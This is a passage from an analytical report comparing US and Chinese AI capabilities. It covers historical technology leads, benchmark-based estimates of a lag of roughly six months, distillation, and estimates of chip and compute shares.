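Yang finds that countries generally began operational forecasts when they acquired a dedicated computer. This suggests that access to hardware mattered, but there are only five countries, and a weather service that has already decided to use computer forecasts will buy a computer. Hardware was not enough in Britain, which had its own machine for six years before a new director, John Mason, insisted on starting within a month of his arrival, over the objections of his staff. The head of the British research programme had worried that machines would take the joy out of forecasting.

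The Swedish case also shows that export controls can help create a competitor. When the State Department signalled in 1948 that it would tightly restrict computer exports, Sweden gave up trying to buy American machines and built its own computer, BESK, with a design heavily influenced by von Neumann's. In the 1960s the United States relaxed its controls, and competition from IBM crushed the Swedish computer industry. Building its own advanced chips would be much harder for a country today than building a computer from an American design was for Sweden.

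The United States later lost its lead in forecasting. According to Yang, by 2025 its weather models performed worse than the European and British ones. The European forecasting supercomputer could run at 30 petaflops (30 million billion calculations a second), compared with 8 for the American weather agency. The United States still had the world's largest supercomputers, but they were in Department of Energy laboratories that did other work. The country's lead in computing therefore helped its forecasters only when the government gave them enough computing power.

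Britain had been ten years behind and ended up ahead, but the reversal took decades, so it is weak evidence against an AI lead that lasts until 2036.

### What the nuclear monopoly achieved

The most useful case for judging the value of a lead is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. The Soviet Union lagged by 49 months in the most powerful weapon in existence, and the American government knew its rival was far behind.

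In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which it would give up its bombs and an international agency would control uranium and nuclear technology everywhere. The permanent members of the UN Security Council would lose their veto on nuclear matters. Stalin refused because other countries could easily have outvoted the Soviet Union. In February 1948 communists took power in Czechoslovakia, and in June Soviet forces blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin. The Americans and British supplied the city by air until the blockade ended the following May.

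The American nuclear monopoly reassured America's allies and may have made Stalin more cautious about a war in Western Europe, though nobody can know what he would have done without it. It did not let the United States settle the future of Eastern Europe on its own terms, and the Soviet Union ended it by its own efforts. Although the lead was long, it was not decisive in the sense used here.

Bostrom thinks that its early nuclear lead may have given the United States a decisive military advantage, or put it in a position to get one. It could have built up its arsenal and threatened to destroy any Soviet nuclear programme, as Bertrand Russell and von Neumann both suggested at the time. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book hosted by KatjaGrace (2014), one participant argued that even the first few bombs might have been enough for world domination. Another replied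 that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and that Stalin might have responded to the loss of a few cities by overrunning the rest of Europe.

The reply is more convincing for the first years of the monopoly, because the United States had at most a few dozen bombs until 1948. By 1949 it had well over a hundred, which would have made a threat more serious. Even then, American leaders would have had to be willing to kill millions of people to keep their lead. A country far ahead in AI might face a similar choice, and *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a race for superintelligence would itself make a great-power war more likely.

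The longest lead in Bostrom's table brought even fewer clear benefits. The United States had missiles with several separately aimed warheads five years before the Soviet Union did. In 1972, midway through that lead, the two countries signed their first agreement to limit nuclear missiles, which let the Soviets keep more launchers than the Americans.

None of the six leads was decisive, but six cases, all involving the same two countries, can't show that decisive leads are rare. Even if 39% of such leads were decisive, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in six.

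Some technological advantages have led to conquest. Participants in the discussion of Bostrom's book cited Cortés and Pizarro, who defeated the Aztec and Inca empires with a few hundred Spaniards each. Others pointed out that both had many local allies and that European diseases did much of the damage. The Spanish had steel, guns and horses, and their opponents had none of them. That gap was much larger than any forecaster expects between American and Chinese AI.

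### Being first and adopting widely

Jeffrey Ding gives a broader reason to doubt the value of being first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that new technologies change the balance of power mainly through widespread use. His theory concerns general-purpose technologies such as electricity. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he explains that technologies have a significant effect only when they reach their potential users, who in this case are spread across almost the whole economy.

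The rise of the United States is one of Ding's main examples. According to a New Yorker article on his book, quoted by his publisher, American companies pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars, four industries often credited with making America the leading economy. Germany had the stronger chemical industry before the First World War, but American factories made wider use of machine tools and standard parts. Ding attributes this to the many ordinary engineers American colleges trained.

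Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that Thomas Edison may have won the electricity race, but his country and descendants did not come to rule the world as a result, and every developed country now has electricity.

Ding's argument about where long-term economic power comes from is persuasive but less conclusive than it may look, because there have been only a few industrial revolutions, and countries that adopt technology widely tend to have other advantages too. The United States in 1900, for example, also had a huge home market and plenty of coal. A country that didn't invent a technology first can use it widely only if the inventor sells or shares it, or if others can copy it. Countries could get electrical technology in these ways, and export controls are an attempt to make that harder with AI.

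In an interview with The Wire China, Ding argued that the United States is better than China at spreading important technologies through its economy. If he is right, a Chinese lead in frontier models might bring China little, and the United States could do well without the best models. Both effects would take decades, so Ding's theory mostly predicts that neither country's AI will have changed the balance of power very much within ten years.

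### Why AI might be different

The usual reply to Ding is that AI, unlike electricity, could help to design its successors, so a small lead might grow quickly.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thinks one project could gain a decisive lead even if AI progress is gradual. In AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, he disputes the common view that many competing projects will trade and steal ideas from each other, as companies did in the Industrial Revolution, so that none gets decisively ahead. He argues that a shorter lead is enough when progress is faster, because each year of lead is then a larger gap in technology. If weapons 30 years more advanced than the enemy's would make an army unbeatable, a three-year lead would do the same once progress was ten times as fast.

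The arithmetic in this argument is correct, but the argument assumes everything speeds up together. AI could design a better missile in a week while the factory still needed two years to build a few hundred. Countries that were behind could also use AI to copy the leader faster. The argument is strongest for cyber operations. A country that suddenly became able to break into almost any computer could steal a rival's AI models or sabotage the rival's data centres without building anything. Its advantage would last until the rival found and repaired the security flaws, which might take months or years for computers in power stations and weapons.

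Aschenbrenner makes the strongest version of the claim in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He writes that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". The comparison supports his claim less than it seems to, because the United States' four-year nuclear monopoly was not decisive. He would have to argue that AI's owner could use it more quickly, or with less bloodshed, than the United States could have used its bombs. This is possible because a leader with enough chips could run millions of copies of a new model at once, whereas the Americans needed years to build a large arsenal.

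In a discussion that KatjaGrace hosted, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. That seems right, and it means history is good evidence against a decisive lead only to the extent that AI progress stays gradual enough for rivals to respond.

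### A split outcome

Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, thinks neither country is likely to win outright. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, he argues that the race is splitting into several contests, over the best models, chips and data centres, the technologies and standards that other countries adopt, and AI in physical systems such as robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one does not automatically bring a lead in the others. He thinks the most plausible outcome is an "asymmetric" AI bipolarity, with each country ahead in different areas.

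Kahl thought this had become more likely in December 2025, when President Trump announced that the government would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip. American companies might then keep the lead in advanced AI services while Chinese companies spread slightly weaker but cheaper systems around the world and built AI into more machines.

Past contests mostly support the argument that a lead in one area of technology doesn't bring a lead in the others. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite while it was well behind in computers, and Japan stayed strong in materials and displays after American companies had taken over software. The argument would fail if a lead in one area came to decide the others, for example if the best models could design better robots and chips than any human team. It includes no probability or date, so it would be hard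 to prove wrong.

A split outcome could also include a very large lead in one area. If American frontier models were three years ahead in 2032 while China dominated robots and cheap AI services, Kahl's forecast would be correct, and so would a prediction that China would be far behind in frontier AI.

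## How far apart American and Chinese AI are today

The best Chinese models of late 2026 are probably about six months behind the best American ones. Estimates made during the year range from five weeks to nine months, while other reports give the gap as a percentage, either 3% or 6%. No tester's estimate is close to the 24 months that this report counts as "far behind". The testers disagree mostly because they chose different tests, different Chinese models and different rules for deciding when two models are equally good.

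### Lags measured in months

The longest record comes from Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Few models have scores on every test in the index, so Epoch AI estimates how hard each test is and how sharply scores on it rise with ability, then finds the ability score that best fits each model's available results. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150.

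For each day from 2023 to late 2025, Epoch AI measured how long it had been since an American model first scored higher than the best Chinese model available that day. It treated models within one point of each other as equal. The lag averaged seven months. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023, and it never fell below four months. Every model that held the top score in those years was American.

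The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a similar lag when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It ran nine benchmarks in five fields and concluded that the model was about eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025.

CAISI's method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Imagine a class in which each student answers some of the questions. A question that only the strongest students get right must be hard, and a student who gets hard questions right must be able. A statistician can estimate both at once, by finding the difficulties and abilities that best explain all the right and wrong answers. CAISI treats models as students and tasks as questions. In its version, the chance of success depends only on the model's ability *θ* minus the task's difficulty *δ*:

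*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

CAISI then converts ability into points, so that a model with 200 more points has three times the odds of solving any given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

The individual results are much less uniform than the single figure of eight months suggests.

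| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 97% |
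| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 96% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 96% |

V4 Pro came within seven points of GPT-5.5 on six benchmarks and trailed by more than 30 on the other three. Part of the reason for the difference is that both models score close to the maximum on the mathematics contests, which leaves little room for a gap. DeepSeek could also have tuned its model to well-known public tests, but not to PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was level with American models that were two months old.

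CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it did not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. But its weighting strongly affects the estimated lag. CAISI gives each of the five fields equal weight, and cybersecurity and abstract reasoning have only one benchmark each. The three benchmarks with large gaps, out of nine, therefore carry half the total weight. Someone who mainly wants a model for science and mathematics could reasonably weight the benchmarks differently and get a much shorter lag.

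CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, responded to CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of earlier DeepSeek models by announcing that "American AI dominates". That is a reason to check CAISI's findings against an outside source. V4 Pro scores 149.2 on Epoch AI's index, just below GPT-5, which is consistent with CAISI's evaluation of the model.

But they disagree about China, because V4 Pro was not the best Chinese model at the time. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, had released Kimi K2.6 four days earlier, and it scored 151.0 on the ECI. American models had reached that level five or six months before. CAISI said only that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, which many people who quote the eight-month figure seem to miss.

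### What a gap of 3% means

Stanford's AI Index used a different kind of measure when it called the gap "effectively closed". The 2.7% gap it reported comes from Arena, where users choose between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Arena turns those votes into ratings like the ones used in chess. In March 2026, the top American model had a rating of 1,503 and the top Chinese model had 1,464.

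A rating gap of 39 points implies that users prefer the leader's answer with a probability of

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) = 0.56

or about 56 times in 100. This is a real result, and it means that many people would hardly notice the difference in everyday use. But most users ask questions that both models can answer well, so their votes reveal little about which model could work alone for a day or find a serious security flaw.

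The percentage means almost nothing because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the gap from 2.7% to 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would widen it to 8.4%, but users would still prefer the leader 56% of the time in either case. As the technology site Tech Jack Solutions points out, Stanford expressed the gap in percentages and did not estimate a time lag.

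According to ChinaTechNews.com, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May 2026 and a record low of 6% in June, down from 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%, also a record low. In late November, the best American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and the best Chinese model scored 47, a gap of 28%.

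These figures do not form a single series, and Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests. Putting them on one chart would give the false impression that China almost caught up with the United States in October and then fell far behind in November. Bloomberg Intelligence's own series may reflect real progress by Chinese laboratories between May and June, but it cannot be compared with the others.

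The size of the gap can depend as much on the task as on the scale used to measure it. In June 2026, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), matched the agentic abilities of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which was then 19 days old. But GLM-5.2 scored 152.0 on the ECI, a level that an American model had passed seven months earlier. Zhipu may well have caught up in agentic coding, which it was concentrating on, while remaining well behind in general. Interconnects' newsletter article *GLM-5.3* described the next version as probably narrower than the best American models.

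### Converting points into months

Dividing a score gap by the leader's rate of progress gives the lag, as in the example of Avonia and Brevia. By Epoch AI's figures, the best American score has risen by 14 points a year, or one point about every 26 days, since OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in September 2024. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it trailed the best American model by 5.2 points, a lag of 4.4 months. Comparable American models had come out 4.4 to 5.3 months before Kimi K3, so the conversion works well in this case.

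Converting points to months works less well for Epoch AI's comparison of open-weight and closed models between January and May 2026. This is nearly a comparison of China with the United States, since the best open-weight models were Chinese and the best closed ones were American. The average gap was 8 points, which converts to almost seven months, but Epoch AI measured the lag directly at four months.

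Much of the difference comes from Epoch AI's rule for a tie. An ECI score is an estimate, so Epoch AI recalculated the index many times with random samples of the test results. It treated an open-weight model as having caught up with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. This rule favors the open-weight model, since the older model will often be slightly better. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher ECI score, the lag rose from four months to six.

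The speed of progress also varied. American scores rose at about 20 points a year between November 2025 and April 2026, and at that rate an 8-point gap is a lag of less than five months. An analyst could therefore reasonably report the same gap as anywhere from four to seven months. Epoch AI found that models that do not reason step by step improved by only 6 points a year, which would make an 8-point gap a lag of 16 months.

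Epoch AI and CAISI measure the backward-looking gap, which even if measured perfectly wouldn't show when China will match today's best American model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calls the time until that happens the forward-looking gap. Following the trend of Chinese scores, scaling01 expected a Chinese model to equal Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it, with a likely range of nine to 14 months. This forecast depends on the trend continuing. The backward-looking gap on the same trend lines was only about six months. The forward-looking gap is longer if the follower is improving more slowly than the leader, or if the leader has just made an unusually large jump.

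### The lag since DeepSeek-R1

The table tracks the lag on one measure, Epoch AI's scores. Each Chinese model listed had the highest Chinese score when it came out. The shorter lag is the time from the release of the first American model with a higher score to the release of the Chinese model, and the longer lag is counted from the release of the last leading American model with a lower score.

| Chinese model | Released | ECI score | American models just below and above it | Lag at release (months) |
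|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1-mini, o1 | 1 to 4 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 | 3 to 4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 | About 7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | o3-pro, GPT-5 | 6 to 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 5 to 6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 to 6 |
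| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 to 5 |

On this measure, the lag grew during 2025 and shrank in the first half of 2026. Changes of a month or two are within the margin of error. Epoch AI's 90% range for Kimi K3 is 154.7 to 159.7 points, which corresponds to a lag of three to seven months.

These are also the dates when China's lag is shortest. After each Chinese release, the lag grows by a day every day until the next one. On 15 July 2026 the best Chinese model was still Qwen3.7-Max, and the lag had reached seven or eight months. Kimi K3 came out the next day and cut it to four or five. Journalists tend to write about the gap when a new Chinese model appears, which may be one reason so many articles report that it is closing.

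Kimi K3 was a very impressive model, but Moonshot's own figures overstated its strength. It beat OpenAI's week-old GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published. As scaling01 pointed out, the 35 included no tests of cybersecurity, very long documents or serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 did worse than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

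The Artificial Analysis index also favoured Kimi K3, which scaling01 put only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on that index, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. Agents and short coding tasks, areas where Chinese laboratories have done particularly well, made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis score. If both countries' trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on the ECI. A prediction of a Chinese lead deserves little confidence if it depends on which of two reasonable indexes the forecaster prefers.

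The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* reports that Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by September, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. American companies had clearly moved ahead again, although ranks exaggerate such changes because a single American company can push a Chinese model down several places by releasing several versions of its own model.

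By late November, press coverage had reversed. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, because the United States had made it harder to rent advanced chips in Asia and American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. The nine-month figure is an estimate of what could happen if distillation became harder, and the article does not explain the calculation. The article also cites Epoch AI's measurement that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

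Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, calculated a much shorter lag for the newest Chinese model. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* describes his method. He uses a fixed early version of an Artificial Analysis index so that changes to the tests cannot affect the comparison. For each open-weight model, he counts the days since a public closed model first scored at least as well. The lag at release was 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. By 3 December, a month after Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, the lag had grown to 93 days.

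The same model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed 65 to 47 on the current version of the Artificial Analysis index. A fixed index becomes easier over time and leaves out new abilities, so it can hide areas where Chinese models are behind. The current version includes a test of how often models make things up, on which Chinese models do poorly, but the index's scores can't be compared with those from before the change. Raschka's result is a good reason to doubt that China suddenly fell far behind in November, but it does not show that the lag in general ability was only two or three months.

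The lag fell from its peak of 14 months in 2024 and has since fluctuated, mostly between three and eight months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, from December 2026, puts it at six and a half months across dozens of tests. The gap may have widened in the autumn, but the evidence is still thin.

Officials' impressions differ more in tone than in substance. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead". The Harvard Crimson reports that Jake Sullivan put the lead at six months, and that his fellow speaker Ylli Bajraktari agreed that the United States was ahead but called the race increasingly "neck and neck". Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* gives a partly psychological explanation for such talk. Chinese models have consistently tested months behind, but many Americans suspect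 that the tests are missing something, and they notice evidence that confirms that fear.

A six-month lag would have to quadruple to two years before China was far behind, and even at its 2024 peak the lag was well short of that. For China to lead, the lag would have to disappear, and as of August 2026 no Chinese model had ever ranked first on the ECI.

### Cyber abilities

The gap seems to be wider in hacking than in general ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI, found the Chinese model Kimi K3 significantly less capable than the latest American models. The most realistic test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. It finished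 the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the strongest American models.

The evaluators used only a few tests and did not give the lag in months. They switched off the American models' safeguards, so they compared what the models can do rather than what the public can do with them. The simulated network had no defenders.

Even so, the result supports the argument that an American lead of a few months could matter for cyber operations. The same evaluation shows that such a lead can shrink quickly. GLM-5.2, the best Chinese model on these tests in June, completed only 11 steps, and Kimi K3 came out a month later.

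### Unreleased models and distillation

Nearly all these measurements use public release dates, but companies finish their models earlier. Anthropic's employees could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. By scaling01's estimate, it would have scored about 161 on the ECI, a level that no public American model reached until 23 April. Counting from the start of Anthropic's internal use would therefore make a lag at that level two months longer.

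Chinese companies also use their models before releasing them, and outsiders rarely know for how long. If both countries' companies waited equally long, the delays would cancel out. The analyst scaling01 thinks American companies do more thorough safety testing, which could add about a month to the true lag. Kimi K3 may also have looked unusually close to the American models in July because American companies were holding back stronger ones, partly because of their cyber abilities. New American models had pushed it down the rankings by September, which fits this explanation.

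But a Chinese laboratory could have a secret model too, and then the published lag would overstate the real one. Testers can also underestimate a model by setting it up badly. CAISI tried to rule this out by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own published results before trusting the other tests CAISI ran.

Distillation is harder to account for because it can both shorten the lag and make it look shorter than it is. If a Chinese model trained on an American model's answers can then solve the same problems, it has really caught up on those problems.

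A model trained mainly by distillation, on another model's answers to popular kinds of questions, can do well on tests that resemble those questions and worse on unfamiliar work. Its test scores would then understate how far it lags. The same is true of models tuned to benchmarks without distillation. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than closed models do, plausibly for this reason. Laboratories outside China also tune their models to benchmarks. Interconnects describes the practice as standard across a remarkable number of laboratories, many of which buy training data for benchmarks they are behind on.

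Nobody outside the companies knows how many months of progress Chinese developers gain by distilling American models. On 8 September 2026, the FBI and two other US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation activities", according to The Korea Times. Beijing replied that many AI companies use distillation and told Washington to stop making unfounded accusations. Distillation could be common and the US accusation still true, since the dispute is mainly about unauthorised access to American models. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described the allegations as still contested.

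To estimate the effect, scaling01 looked for a point when Chinese progress sped up suspiciously. Chinese scores on the Artificial Analysis index have risen faster than American ones since about August to October 2025, even though American laboratories have more compute and better models to help them. This is weak evidence, as scaling01 admits. Catching up may be easier than inventing because the leader has already shown which direction works. The comparison also used the two Chinese laboratories that had improved fastest, which makes a sudden rise more likely to appear by chance.

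Distillation helps explain why the lag has stayed small without disappearing. A developer can't start copying a model's answers until it has access to the model, and then it needs time to train on them. If American companies managed to stop this, the lag would probably grow, and how much it grew would be the best evidence yet of how much Chinese laboratories had depended on distillation.

### Who uses AI more

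A country with slightly worse models could still benefit more from AI. The United States leads in the available figures on use, but most of these figures cover companies rather than whole economies.

80,000 Hours reports that ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week. The six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Neither comparison shows which country's population uses AI more. ChatGPT's users are spread worldwide, while ByteDance's are probably concentrated in China, where 380 million people would be more than a quarter of the population. Revenue is also a poor measure of use, because Chinese companies charge less and publish most of their best models for anyone to run without paying them.

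Downloads show how far the open-weight models have spread. CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. Kimi K2 Thinking spread less widely, although CAISI judged in December 2025 that it had been the most capable Chinese model at its release. In its first month, people downloaded it a tenth as often as they had DeepSeek-R1 and less than a twentieth as often as an open-weight model from OpenAI. Many downloads come from abroad. An American start-up that builds its product on a Chinese model adds to China's influence over the technology, but it also makes the American economy more productive.

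Current evidence is too weak to show whether China is making up for its lag in models by using AI more. To compare the two economies properly, researchers would need to ask firms in both countries the same questions about what they use AI for and how much time or money it saves. Company user counts cannot replace such a survey.

### Europe and other countries

Europe is already close to being "far behind". Its best-known developer, the French company Mistral, released Mistral Medium 3.5 in April 2026. Epoch AI gives it 142.5 points, about the level that OpenAI's o1 had reached 16 months earlier and more than eight points below the best Chinese model of that month. Mistral's best model of July 2024 was only three or four months behind the American frontier, and its best model of May 2025 was about eight months behind, so the lag has roughly doubled each year. Unless a European company has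 released a better model since April, the lag will pass 24 months in December 2026. Britain is harder to classify, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and builds frontier models but belongs to an American company. The United Arab Emirates published several Falcon models in 2023 and 2024, but the best of them, Falcon-180B, was already well below GPT-4. Most other countries have never had a model near the frontier.

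## Chips and computing power: present shares and projections

American companies have perhaps five to sixteen times as much AI computing power as Chinese companies. This is the best evidence for predictions of an American lead, and the gap is much wider than the one between the two countries' best models, which are about six months apart. But the ratio depends heavily on which chips a researcher counts, and using it to forecast a lead in models requires several more assumptions.

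### Where 7, 11 and 16 to 1 come from

The ratio of 7 to 1 seems to come from Epoch AI, which used customs records and chip production data to estimate where the world's new AI hardware has gone. Dan Wang gives the same ratio in Freedom Frequency without citing a source. According to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, the United States received about 72% of the computing power supplied between 2022 and June 2026, and China less than 10%. The American share of new supply rose from 60–63% a year in 2022–2024 to 78% in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI counted chips by the country they went to, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia presumably count as Malaysian.

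Anthropic cites "one study" that forecast America would have 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if the US government tightened its restrictions. The ratio may already be about that high, since AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts it between 9 and 12 to 1.

Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, applies the 16-to-1 ratio to training compute and attributes it to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. 80,000 Hours applies the same ratio to all AI computing power. These quantities differ because companies use much of their compute to serve customers rather than to train models.

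ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the most transparent count of China's computing power. It converts every chip into "H100-equivalents" by dividing the chip's peak operations per second by those of Nvidia's H100, a leading chip from 2022.

| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
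| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A colleague independently reached nearly the same total by estimating how much compute China would need to train and run its models. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of them, or about 14 million. That is five times China's 2.8 million. Leaving out the chips that China rents raises the ratio to almost 8 to 1, so much of the disagreement comes from whether to count rented chips.

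Estimates of how much computing power Chinese companies rent are very uncertain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives bounds of 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, and the upper bound would be almost half of the world's AI compute. Estimates of smuggling are almost as uncertain. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 alone from 240,000 to 312,000 when US prosecutors charged people linked to Supermicro. For all smuggling through 2025, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median of 660,000 and a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

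According to ChinaTalk's figures, about two-thirds of the compute that China can use comes from chips it bought, smuggled or rented from foreign suppliers, nearly all of them American.

### The projection for Huawei and Nvidia

Anthropic's figures for Huawei, 4% of Nvidia's aggregate processing performance in 2026 and 2% in 2027, come from *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. McGuire multiplied the performance of each chip by the number that each company would make. He took the performance figures from the companies' published roadmaps, which run to 2028. He made his own assumptions about production, starting from public estimates and a statement by Nvidia's chief executive.

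| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips (millions) | 4.5 | 6.75 | 10.1 |
| Huawei chips, median case (millions) | 0.4 | 1 | 2 |
| Huawei chips, high case (millions) | 0.8 | 2 | 4 |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

The figures Anthropic quotes come from McGuire's high case, which he deliberately made generous to Huawei. In his median case, Huawei produces less than 3% as much computing power as Nvidia, and that figure falls to 1% by 2027.

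Most of the gap comes from chip quality. In the high case for 2027, Huawei makes 40% as many chips as Nvidia but only 2% as much computing power, so the average Nvidia chip has to be at least 15 times as powerful. On Huawei's own roadmap, its new chips for 2026 have less processing performance than the Ascend 910C it already sells. McGuire suggests this may be because few or none of the earlier chips came from Chinese factories, since the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC illicitly made nearly three million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. If so, part of the "Chinese-designed" row in ChinaTalk's count is a poor guide to what China can make for itself.

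Other estimates differ more on quantity than on the conclusion. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites an Institute for Progress estimate that puts Huawei's relative output at 1% to 2%. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is much more optimistic, estimating that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. But SMIC has other customers, and a die is useless for AI without memory.

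Huawei's chips also look worst when measured by processing performance. In a comparison by Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's Rubin performs 17 to 25 times as many low-precision operations per second as Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT but reads its memory only about five times as fast. Memory speed is often the limit when a company runs a finished model for users, so Huawei's chips are less far behind at that than at training.

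The projection leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, and including them would widen the American lead. It also leaves out all the American chips that China buys, smuggles or rents. Those chips explain why the United States, by 80,000 Hours' figures, makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China but has only 16 times as much to use.

### Lithography, yield and memory

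A chip factory builds a processor in layers and uses light to print each layer's pattern. SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, so it has to use older ones whose light has a much longer wavelength, and print the finest layers in several passes. McGuire judges that export controls have left SMIC stuck at the 7-nanometre generation, which Nvidia last used for an AI chip in 2020.

Every extra pass takes machine time and is another opportunity for a misalignment or a speck of dust to ruin the chip. The share of chips that work is called the yield. In the simplest model, defects fall at random over the silicon, and a die of area *A* works with probability

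*Y* = e^(−*AD*)

where *D* is the average number of defects per square centimetre. Suppose a good factory has 0.1 defects per square centimetre and a struggling one has 0.3. For a phone processor of 1 square centimetre, the yields are 90% and 74%, which the struggling factory can live with. For an AI processor of 6 square centimetres they are 55% and 17%. (Real yields are higher, because designers can switch off a faulty part and sell the rest.) Huawei's success in putting an advanced chip in a phone therefore shows little about whether it can make millions of AI chips.

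A working processor then needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* says each Ascend 910C uses eight stacks. The United States banned sales of this memory to China in December 2024. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could get as many as 1.5 million dies made in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacks enough memory.

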